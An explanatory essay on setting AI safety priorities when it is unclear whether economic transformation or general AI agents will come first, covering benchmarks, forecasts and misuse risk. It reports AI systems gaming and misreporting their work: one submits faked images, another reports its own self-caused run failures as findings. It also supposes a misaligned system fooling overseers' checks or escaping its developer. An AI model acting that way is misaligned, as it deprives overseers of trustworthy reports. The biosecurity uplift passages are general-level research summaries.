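# Setting AI safety priorities when the order of economic transformation and general AI agents is unknown

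## Two milestones and the orders in which they can arrive

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through their own behavior or through how people use them. Planning in the field depends on two future events. One is the point at which AI has changed the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The other is the arrival of a general agent, an AI system that can plan and carry out nearly any task a skilled person can do at a computer, with little supervision. These events could happen at different times, and nobody knows which will come first. Planners often treat them as one event because they assume the agent would bring the change with it. Foundations, governments and research groups have to commit money and people without knowing the order.

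### Transformative AI, a matter of effects

The term "transformative AI" comes from philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was preparing the ground for Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, to make AI risk a major priority. He wanted a term that did not depend on how closely a system resembled a human mind. Transformative AI, in his rough definition, is AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He added a more detailed test, which a system can pass in any of three ways:

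- It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that make up most full-time jobs or earn more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Later writers moved the threshold. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, defined transformative AI as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". He deliberately set the threshold between the reorganisation of an industry and a new industrial revolution, because large changes can have unimpressive beginnings. Few people would have seen a revolution in the first steam engines. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, split the term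 into levels. Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI changes most of life, as electricity did. Only radically transformative AI matches the agricultural and industrial revolutions. At every level the change is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group has the knowledge and resources to undo it. Everyday usage stayed so loose that Open Philanthropy published a note stressing that it meant something much larger than the usual talk of a "4th industrial revolution".

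The industrial-revolution scale is the useful one for questions of order, but only if transformative AI means AI that has already had effects on that scale. Most of these definitions instead describe what AI could do. Karnofsky expected that any system with general human-level ability would probably pass his detailed test because of the jobs it could perform. On that reading, a general agent sitting unused in a laboratory is already transformative, so by definition general agents cannot arrive before transformative AI.

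### General agents, a matter of ability

A system of broad human-level ability is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the term has become unreliable. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that its meaning has drifted since it left the technical literature. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) instead chose the term "proto-AGI" for the same launch, because the public evidence did not show robust human-level intelligence across the full range of real life.

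Tests of ability mark a milestone more reliably than announcements do, though people set different thresholds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which lays out the AI company Google DeepMind's safety plan, assumes a system at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. In *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*, the AI forecaster sets a higher threshold, AI that is better than the best humans at any task a person could do remotely at a computer, and expects it to be reached in the early 2030s. A general agent needs only the competence of a skilled person, but it must also work with little supervision, which a high test score does not guarantee.

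The choice of thresholds alone can reverse the order. Pairing Dafoe's moderate threshold for transformation with Cotra's demanding one for agents tends to put transformation first. Agents are much more likely to come first if transformation requires a new industrial revolution and an agent need only match a competent office worker. Two people could therefore agree on every event of the next twenty years and still disagree about which milestone came first. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the dispute over whether AGI will prove transformative is more a philosophical one about how technological change works than a factual one about the technology. Even if that is so, fixing both thresholds in advance removes the part of the dispute that is only about words.

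### Each without the other

A narrow tool is an AI system or service that is built for one kind of task and does not pursue open-ended goals across domains. A government could use such tools to sort through camera footage of its citizens and their messages and payments, replacing the many clerks and informers that mass surveillance used to need. Karnofsky listed a leap in surveillance of this kind among the ways AI might transform the world without AGI, though he cautioned that whether it counted would depend on the details. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, describes a more extreme case in which a totalitarian state uses AI, without any general agent, to defeat its rivals and keep itself in power indefinitely. Narrow tools could also transform the economy. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, drawing on the engineer Eric Drexler's model of AI as a collection of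 services, think that separate systems could together replace most current jobs.

For the opposite case, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), imagine a much more competent successor to o3, an OpenAI model that could search the web and use software tools as it reasoned. The successor always finds the right web page, and if asked to play chess it downloads a chess program and wins. It would meet several common definitions of AGI, but they still expect it to fail badly at many real jobs, so it is doubtful that it counts as a general agent. Their medical research example fits the case better because the obstacle is outside the AI system. People will not let AI systems run large medical experiments on humans unsupervised, so no system can do all of a medical researcher's job, however capable it is. Imas, Koh and Legg also separate skill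 from economic effect in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (2026). In their account, economic transformation depends on thresholds of coordination between agents, which tests of a single AI system working alone do not measure.

### Three scenarios

Three scenarios follow.

In a transformation-first world, narrow tools and services have already remade the economy and institutions by the time general agents arrive. The people dealing with those agents may have different governments from today's and much better tools.

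In an agent-first world with slow diffusion, general agents exist, perhaps for years, before they change much outside the companies that build them. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, governments and daily life. It takes time to develop products, train staff, reorganise workplaces and pass new laws, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the process takes decades.

If general AI agents arrive first and rapidly improve themselves, they do AI research that produces better agents, and capability climbs steeply in an intelligence explosion. Economic transformation still comes second, but the gap might be too short for a legislature to pass any laws.

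If general agents arrive before the world has changed, the change that follows could still be fast. Electricity spread slowly because other people had to take it up, but general agents could have large effects without wide adoption. The most direct way is for a developer to use them in its own research, which requires no one outside the company to adopt them. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that automated research would produce more AI systems and more efficient ones, which would automate still more research, in a runaway loop that left very little calendar time to notice problems. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* places such effects before mass unemployment even becomes possible. Cotra describes how the loop might extend to the physical world, with AI systems directing human workers to build robots that, within a year or two, run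 chip factories and gather raw materials without human labour.

Convergence Analysis adds the more basic point that the term "adoption" suits a tool that does nothing until somebody uses it. With powerful agents, the pace of change may depend on the agents' goals and capabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to both arguments. They expect the cost of computing and the slow collection of real-world data to keep limiting research, and they insist that people can decline to give capable systems power to act. They also grant that they could be wrong about self-improvement, and recommend early-warning systems for it. *AGI is not a milestone* adds that AGI might come long before self-improvement, or long after it. A planner who counts on slow diffusion to provide years of delay is therefore assuming, in addition to the order of the milestones, that automated research will not accelerate uncontrollably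 and that agents will act only where people let them.

### Five kinds of harm

Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with AI, as when a hacker attacks a power network with an AI system's help. Shah and colleagues apply the word only to uses that go against the developer's intent, which excludes a government that builds its own system for repression.

An AI system is misaligned when it acts against the intent of its developers or users without anyone meaning it to. Alignment work tries to prevent this. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, a system gives its overseers confident answers that pass their checks, even though it has learned enough to identify them as false.

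An accident is harm that occurs without a hostile person or a system working against its makers. For example, an AI agent running an electricity grid might overload a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed repair. Shah and colleagues call such cases mistakes and expect ordinary safety engineering to make the severe ones rare. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) used "accident" more broadly, to cover all unintended behaviour, including misalignment.

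Structural risk comes from how AI changes incentives and institutions, rather than from a single malicious user or faulty system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate it with the railways of 1914. The trains worked as designed, but their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, this helped cause and widen the First World War.

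Power concentration means a small group using AI to gain control over a state, an economy or the world. The standard example is Dafoe's "robust totalitarianism", in which automated lie detection, manipulation, autonomous weapons and pervasive sensors shift control from the public to its leaders.

Real cases will mix misalignment and misuse. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers. A remedy for one harm can also worsen another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since an obedient system is also useful to a person with terrible aims. A planner who works on everything at once therefore cannot assume that the efforts won't undermine each other.

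### Why the order might matter

*The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the fullest case that order should guide priorities. It argues that early transformations affect who holds power, what tools are available and how well people understand their situation, and that these changes shape the conditions for every later transformation. Lizka, who wrote the article with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut, warned elsewhere that preparation that assumes "present reality + AGI" could turn out to be nearly worthless. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone had earlier raised a related worry that if radical change arrives with no lesser change before it, there will be few warning signs and preparation has to look quite different. Their historical examples differ, since steam power led to much wider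 transformation but nuclear weapons did not.

Forethought sketches three hypothetical paths. In the *silent intelligence explosion*, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement. The world then suddenly faces superintelligent agents, which are far beyond human ability, with institutions much like today's. On this path, preparing to automate safety research looks especially important, preparing for a coordinated slowdown may be worth trying, and most other problems can wait.

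In the *turbocharged economy*, AI systems take on ever larger tasks and drive growth across many sectors. People learn by trial and error to handle roughly human-level agents, while fortunes grow and large numbers of workers lose their jobs. An intelligence explosion comes later. According to the longer newsletter edition of the article, *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, this scenario makes proposals that require strong political will more realistic, but governments may fall behind private groups, and somebody should prepare for that.

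On the *epistemics first* path, AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. If this goes well, leaders understand their strategic position far better than anyone can today, and large-scale cooperation may become feasible. If it goes badly, their AI assistants mislead them. Either way, plans that depend on today's ways of making collective decisions lose value.

Forethought's three scenarios fit these orders unevenly. The silent intelligence explosion matches the agent-first world with rapid self-improvement almost exactly. Epistemics first belongs in the transformation-first world, although the change might barely show up in economic statistics and could fall well short of a new industrial revolution. The turbocharged economy looks transformation-first, but near-human agents do much of the transforming, so the milestones overlap, and which comes first depends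 on how capable a system must be to count as a general agent. None of the scenarios includes general agents that exist but spread slowly, which is the world Narayanan and Kapoor consider most likely, so anyone who plans from these scenarios alone will leave it out.

The claim itself could fail in two ways. General agents might come so fast that nothing else has time to spread. Forethought doubts this, because today's systems already seem close to being able to drive important changes and because technology rarely advances in large jumps. Or the same measures might turn out best whatever the order, in which case learning the order would be interesting and of little use. Illustrative stories cannot rule that out, and these come without probabilities; their authors are more confident that sequence matters than in any particular sequence. The way to find out is to take a planner's decisions one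 at a time and see which of them change:

1. Judge which order is under way.
2. If tools come first, choose which misuse risks to put first.
3. Rank power concentration and structural harm in that same world.
4. If general agents come first, estimate how much time slow diffusion gives alignment work.
5. Decide whether to try to change the order.
6. Divide money and people between the orders.
7. Choose laws and policies that hold up in both.
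8. Choose research that pays off in both.

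## Judging which order is under way

The order will be certain only in hindsight, but evidence about it builds up earlier. To use that evidence, a planner chooses indicators for each milestone and writes down what to expect of them in each scenario before looking at the data. Someone who looks at the data first can fit almost any figures to the scenario they favour.

### What to watch

The useful indicators of general agency measure how an AI system handles whole pieces of work without help. They include the length of the tasks it can finish, how often a paying client would accept the result, and how good its judgement is when there is no answer key. The useful indicators of economic transformation are the share of working hours in which people use AI, output per hour, total output and employment. The number of people who have tried a chatbot is weak evidence about either milestone.

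| Indicator | Transformation-first | Agent-first, slow diffusion | Agent-first, rapid self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task AI finishes alone | Levels off, or grows only in a few fields | Climbs towards months of human work | Climbs at a quickening pace |
| Whole projects a client would accept | Few outside some trades | Nearly all, for years before the economy changes | Nearly all, soon after developers have such systems internally |
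| Working hours that involve AI | High | Low for years | Still low when the loop starts |
| Productivity and output | Above past trends for years | Near past trends | Near past trends, then a sharp break |
| Pace of AI research at developers | Somewhat faster | Faster, until computing and data limit it | Faster, with the speed-up itself growing |

Economic statistics will do little to help distinguish the two agent-first worlds until rapid self-improvement is far advanced. The pace of research inside AI companies would distinguish them earlier, but outsiders have a poor view of it. A transformation-first world is easier to recognise because the economy should be changing while AI systems still can't do most jobs in full.

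### Agency at the end of 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of agency, the time horizon. It measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length is in human working time, so a model with a 27-hour horizon doesn't necessarily run for 27 hours.

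Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which amounts to a tenfold rise each year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If that pace held, the horizon would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027.

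METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But an error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The trend could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because it would then have understated how long those tasks take.

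The same proportional increase in task length also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though each is a tenfold increase. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of the time a task takes humans, so the recent gains were harder to achieve than some of the early ones.

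A single measurement deserves little weight. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), one new model had scored about 12 hours and her guess already seemed much too low. That model's confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, but METR had changed the tasks by then, so the two numbers are only loosely comparable.

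A computer can check the answers to most of these tasks, so developers can train models on them by rewarding success automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and cautions that it may not extend to other work. METR's tests of judgement support this caution. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

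The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary paid work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, human reviewers compare each AI system's work with a professional's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

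When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system passed 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort in November, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Better models account for only part of that rise. For the July round, the testers added a second AI agent that played a demanding client and sent work back for correction. They also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 a project and the other models $50. A planner estimating what AI can do may count such help, since an employer could buy it too, but should be wary of projecting the rise forward as if better models alone had produced it.

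The index also gives a reason not to let AI grade the work. 新智元 reports that automated reviewers overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D file and checking its geometry. The projects that took people longest were also not the hardest for AI, so METR's time horizons do not carry over to this kind of work.

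In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on the work of staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and graded them by the standard they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, but their work on every task needed to be rejected or revised. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and none of the six met the employee standard.

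The most sceptical reading comes from the writer Ramez Naam, who compared benchmark forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he calculates the length of task that the same models can complete with 80% success. The lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times those implied by OpenAI's data and 41 times those implied by Google's. Naam also considers the objection that some real assignments may be impossible for anyone. Even a large correction for such assignments would leave AI far less dependable at work than on tests.

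As of December 2026, general agents in the full sense have not arrived. The best system fails most freelance projects, but it passes about sixteen times as many as the best system did a year earlier.

### Transformation at the end of 2026

Hong and colleagues think AI's economic impact is growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. That impact is hard to measure partly because adoption figures usually count users and leave out how much they use AI. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the survey as evidence of slow diffusion. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that hours are a poor measure of importance.

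The survey is far too old to describe the present, but the arithmetic behind it is still useful. Its estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range follow from one formula:

productivity gain ≈ share of working hours with AI × share of time saved in those hours

The time saved is 25% in each case. At that rate, a 10% rise in productivity would require people to use AI in 40% of all working hours. A planner can put the newest survey's figures into the formula and see whether they could support a claim of transformation. Counts of firms that have adopted AI cannot be used in it, since a firm may count as an adopter because one department bought a subscription. The formula also omits agents that do whole tasks without a person working alongside them, so it will become less reliable as agents improve.

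Growth in total output is an even slower signal. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AGI is not a milestone* that annual growth in the Industrial Revolution averaged below 3%, and was remarkable because it persisted for decades. At 3% a year, an economy takes about 23 years to double. A single year of 3% growth could belong to a new industrial revolution or be an ordinary good year. They add that the internet barely affected output, so flat growth figures cannot rule out large changes in how people live.

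Employment offers a more suggestive sign. In November 2026, Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* reported an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US that white-collar employment in the United States was 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the researchers named AI only as a possible cause. The timing suggests that AI is not the whole explanation, because the decline began two years before the best models could manage an hour-long software task.

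A few fields have already changed. By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* In software, Anthropic reports that its newest models helped its engineers move programs from one system to another when doing so would otherwise have been infeasible. These are narrow transformations at most on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale. They are also weak evidence for a tools-first path, because they rely on the same general-purpose models that lead the tests of agency.

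### Scoring the joint forecasts of November 2025

Two camps have shaped much of the debate about speed. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, forecasts that AI will automate AI research and that superintelligence will follow. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. The two groups co-wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which sets out forecasts they share.

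The forecasters thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat experts on all the capability benchmarks that the leading developers were then citing. AI is on course to do so. On one of these benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge in many disciplines, the best score was 8% in early 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools in November 2026. Cotra noted that by March METR's older software tasks were nearly too easy to separate the best models. The forecasters deserve only modest credit, though, because they said only that this outcome was possible.

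None of them would have been much surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They expected systems that do well on average but occasionally fail in ways no travel agent would, for instance by not making the booking and then lying about it. That date is still three years away, but GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake in Epoch's pilot experiment, so the forecast still looks sound.

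Their forecast about science has fared worst. They expected AI systems to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduced a completely new construction. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI appeared that month. Anthropic's newest models have also solved two open problems in black hole physics.

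If mathematics counts as science, the forecast failed more than two years early. One could still argue that AI did not make these discoveries "independently", since people had posed these famous problems and METR's tests suggest that AI remains poor at deciding what is worth investigating. That argument may justify the forecast's wording, but it does not justify the general expectation that AI would still have made no discoveries of its own by 2029.

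The forecasters also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They meant systems that learn, adapt and work with one another at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything faster and more cheaply. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, each later than their own estimate when the scenario appeared in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date, but they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

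None of those dates has arrived, but some observers think events are ahead of the scenario. METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as before, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts this acceleration several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

When a forecast that both camps shared comes true, it gives no reason to prefer either one. The two sides met for two days in July 2025 to look for strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none. The early proofs are a little more informative, because they favour whoever expected faster progress. But they are only limited evidence against the view that AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected benchmark scores to rise sharply without jobs disappearing at the same rate,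 and great theorems alongside a slow-moving economy are what one would expect if general agents come first and spread slowly.

### A worked update

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if agents come first ÷ probability of the evidence if transformation comes first)

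Suppose a planner starts with even odds (1 to 1) that general agents come before economic transformation. The evidence at the end of 2026 is steep gains on tests of agency and little sign yet of a transformed economy. The planner judges this evidence three times as likely if agents come first as it would be if transformation did. The odds become 3 to 1, so the probability that agents come first is 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%.

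These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the factor of three. It should not be much larger, because 2026 could look the same if AI tools transform the economy before general agents arrive. Agents might stall for years at tasks that need judgement while supervised AI services spread through offices. A planner who starts at even odds but uses a factor of one and a half ends with a 60% chance that agents come first. Starting at 25% and using the factor of three gives 50%.

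Counting the same evidence several times is a worse mistake than choosing a slightly wrong factor. METR's horizons, the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's benchmark findings cover many of the same models from the same few companies, so together they should count for little more than one of them alone. If the planner treated all three as independent evidence, each worth a factor of three, the odds would rise to 27 to 1, or about 96%.

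The 75% also covers both agent-first worlds. The economy would probably change slowly at first in each, so the planner needs evidence about research inside the AI companies to divide the 75% between them.

### How the answer moves with the meaning of "general"

If we define a general agent leniently, as a system that can finish most day-long computer tasks whose results can be checked, then today's models qualify and general agents have come before economic transformation.

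The example's 75% is a reasonable illustration under the ordinary definition, a system that does nearly any skilled computer work with little supervision. A demanding definition, such as strong AGI, lowers that figure. Even the *AI 2027* authors' median forecasts left four to nine years after 2026 for less capable systems to remake the economy. With the demanding definition, a planner might judge the 2026 record equally likely under either order, which would leave the odds at 1 to 1.

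Some definitions of AGI settle the order in advance. OpenAI's 2018 definition required systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". As Narayanan and Kapoor observe, this describes the world as much as the system, because it depends on where people let AI work and how they reorganise around it. By that standard, AGI and economic transformation arrive more or less together. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory and that it would have to develop through feedback from real use, so extensive diffusion would come before it or alongside it.

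### Common misreadings

Benchmark scores do not measure adoption, though many people read them that way. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes readers taking METR's chart to mean that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, though the chart covers software tasks. Benchmark makers choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train towards the tests. Hong and colleagues also explain that when work meets two-thirds of the requirements, a person must still find and fix the mistakes, so it frees less labour than one would expect from the score. Once the work is good enough, the employer hands the task over to AI, as Epoch had already done with part of its chart-making. Scores can therefore rise for a long time with little economic effect before a large effect appears within months.

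The opposite mistake is to infer that AI is weak because adoption is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow diffusion includes a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases. They also found that most systems for making decisions about individuals still rely on decades-old statistics. The AI Futures Project answers that hospitals and courts are among the most careful adopters, and that the boldest adopters set the pace. While hospitals deliberated over official systems, doctors were already asking ChatGPT for advice, and one study from about 2024 found that 76% of them did so.

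This reply is stronger for AI research or war, where a few bold adopters are enough, than for economy-wide productivity, where slow adopters such as hospitals lower the average.

Relying on public models is a third source of error, because developers have stronger systems before they release them. METR (2026) dates its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, almost seven weeks before Anthropic released the model. METR thought it unlikely that even this model could fully automate AI research and development, so a hidden lead need not mean that general agents already exist. But outsiders cannot measure the lead well. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Naam's sceptical case has the same gap, since he uses little or no Anthropic data and lists the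 possibility that Anthropic is far ahead as an objection to his argument. It is safest to treat the public record as a minimum and allow for at least a couple of months of hidden progress.

### Readings that would change the verdict

On the ordinary definition, the record favours agents coming first, but it doesn't show how quickly the economy would follow. The cut-offs below are judgement calls, and a planner could reasonably choose others, as long as they are fixed before the figures come in.

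- **General agents have arrived.** The leading systems pass nine in ten Remote Labor Index projects on an ordinary budget and meet Epoch's employee standard in every category, including the open-ended ones. If productivity is still near its past trend at that point, agents came first.
- **Transformation is pulling ahead.** Scores on the Remote Labor Index stay near half through 2027, and the task lengths in OpenAI's and Google's internal data barely grow. Meanwhile the share of working hours that involve AI rises steeply, and output per hour runs well above trend for several years.
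- **AI explains the missing white-collar jobs.** The shortfall is widest in the occupations and firms that use AI most, and their output holds up with fewer people. A shortfall that is just as wide where people hardly use AI would point to another cause.
- **AI judgement is catching up.** METR's researchers start using evaluations that AI systems designed. This would remove one of the best reasons for thinking that agents will stall short of generality.
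- **Slow diffusion is giving way to rapid self-improvement.** METR's doubling time shortens several times in a row, and independent testers with inside access find the gap between internal and public models widening.

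## If tools come first: which misuse risks to put first

The worked example left a one-in-four chance that narrow tools and services transform the economy before general agents arrive. In that world, deliberate misuse could do great damage long before the transformation is complete, because the delays that hold back other users hardly affect an attacker, who needs only an account or a downloaded model.

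In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, even though they expect slow diffusion elsewhere. They instead judge misuse risk by whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. Slow diffusion is therefore no reason for a planner to dismiss misuse. It may even make misuse worse, because hospitals and other targets would also be slow to adopt defences.

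Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* predicts that if AI progress stays as uneven as it has been, the first society-wide harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in everything else.

### Four questions for ranking misuse

A planner can compare misuse risks by asking the same four questions about each:

1. How severe is the harm if an attack succeeds, and can anyone undo it?
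2. How many people could carry out the attack with AI's help?
3. Which steps would stay hard because AI gives little help with them?
4. How long will it take defenders to get the same tool and put it to use?

The first three fit into a rough formula:

expected harm ≈ number of attempts × chance that every step succeeds × harm per success

Suppose an attack has five steps and an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. If AI makes one step certain, the chance doubles to about 6%. If a new defence then cuts the chance of completing another step from 50% to 5%, the overall chance falls to about 0.6%, well below where it started. One well-defended step can outweigh a lot of AI help with the others. These numbers are illustrative, and real steps are not independent, because a skilled attacker does well at several of them and a patient one tries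 again.

The number of attempts can matter more than each attempt's chance of success. If AI doubles the chance of success and also makes ten times as many people willing to try, expected harm rises twentyfold. The answer to the fourth question determines how long it stays that high.

### Biology

Early worries about chatbots and biological weapons relied on written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Researchers have since tested whether beginners can turn such knowledge into results, and the findings differ sharply between computer work and laboratory work.

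Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, helped beginners a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices spent up to 13 hours on tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with access to LLMs did significantly better on nearly all the tasks, and could match or exceed experts.

In the laboratory, AI gave novices little or no advantage. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the companies' safety filters. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together stood in for building a virus. In the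 AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be chance.

The AI group did get further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). The models of mid-2025 may have made no difference to a beginner's chances, and they probably did not triple them.

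The need for hands-on skill may protect the world from amateurs less than it first appeared. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reexamined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the AI. In one task, 56 people had appeared to make the right choices at the computer, and only 12 of them (21%) had then succeeded at the bench. The reanalysis found that only 29 had made the right choices, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41%. The models had frequently given wrong advice, and the 2026 models no longer make several of the worst mistakes.

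Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Both analyses come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which produced the first with the research institute RAND. Both give good reason to expect more from a repeat of the trial with current models, but they can't replace one. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes OpenAI's November tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which included a simulated laboratory workflow. A simulation doesn't show how well a beginner would do the same work by hand.

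Beginners may also not be the people to worry about most. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The five biological cases in it all involved scientists whose research with Claude could have had weapons uses, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026). These cases suggest that trials with undergraduates miss an important group, though five cases at one company are too few to show how common such work is, and research with a possible weapons use doesn't prove bad intent.

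Trained people can also do the most with specialised design models, which are narrow tools in the strict sense. MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition (2026) describes a case in which users reversed the purpose of a drug-discovery model and it generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. These were computer designs that someone would still have had to make and test. The same article reports that quite a few scientists consider today's safeguards sufficient.

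Until recently, these models also required specialist computing skills. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* finds that general-purpose AI agents can increasingly do some of the design work on their own. More people can therefore use the specialised models, and experts can try far more designs, so the distinction between narrow tools and chatbots matters less.

### Cyber attack

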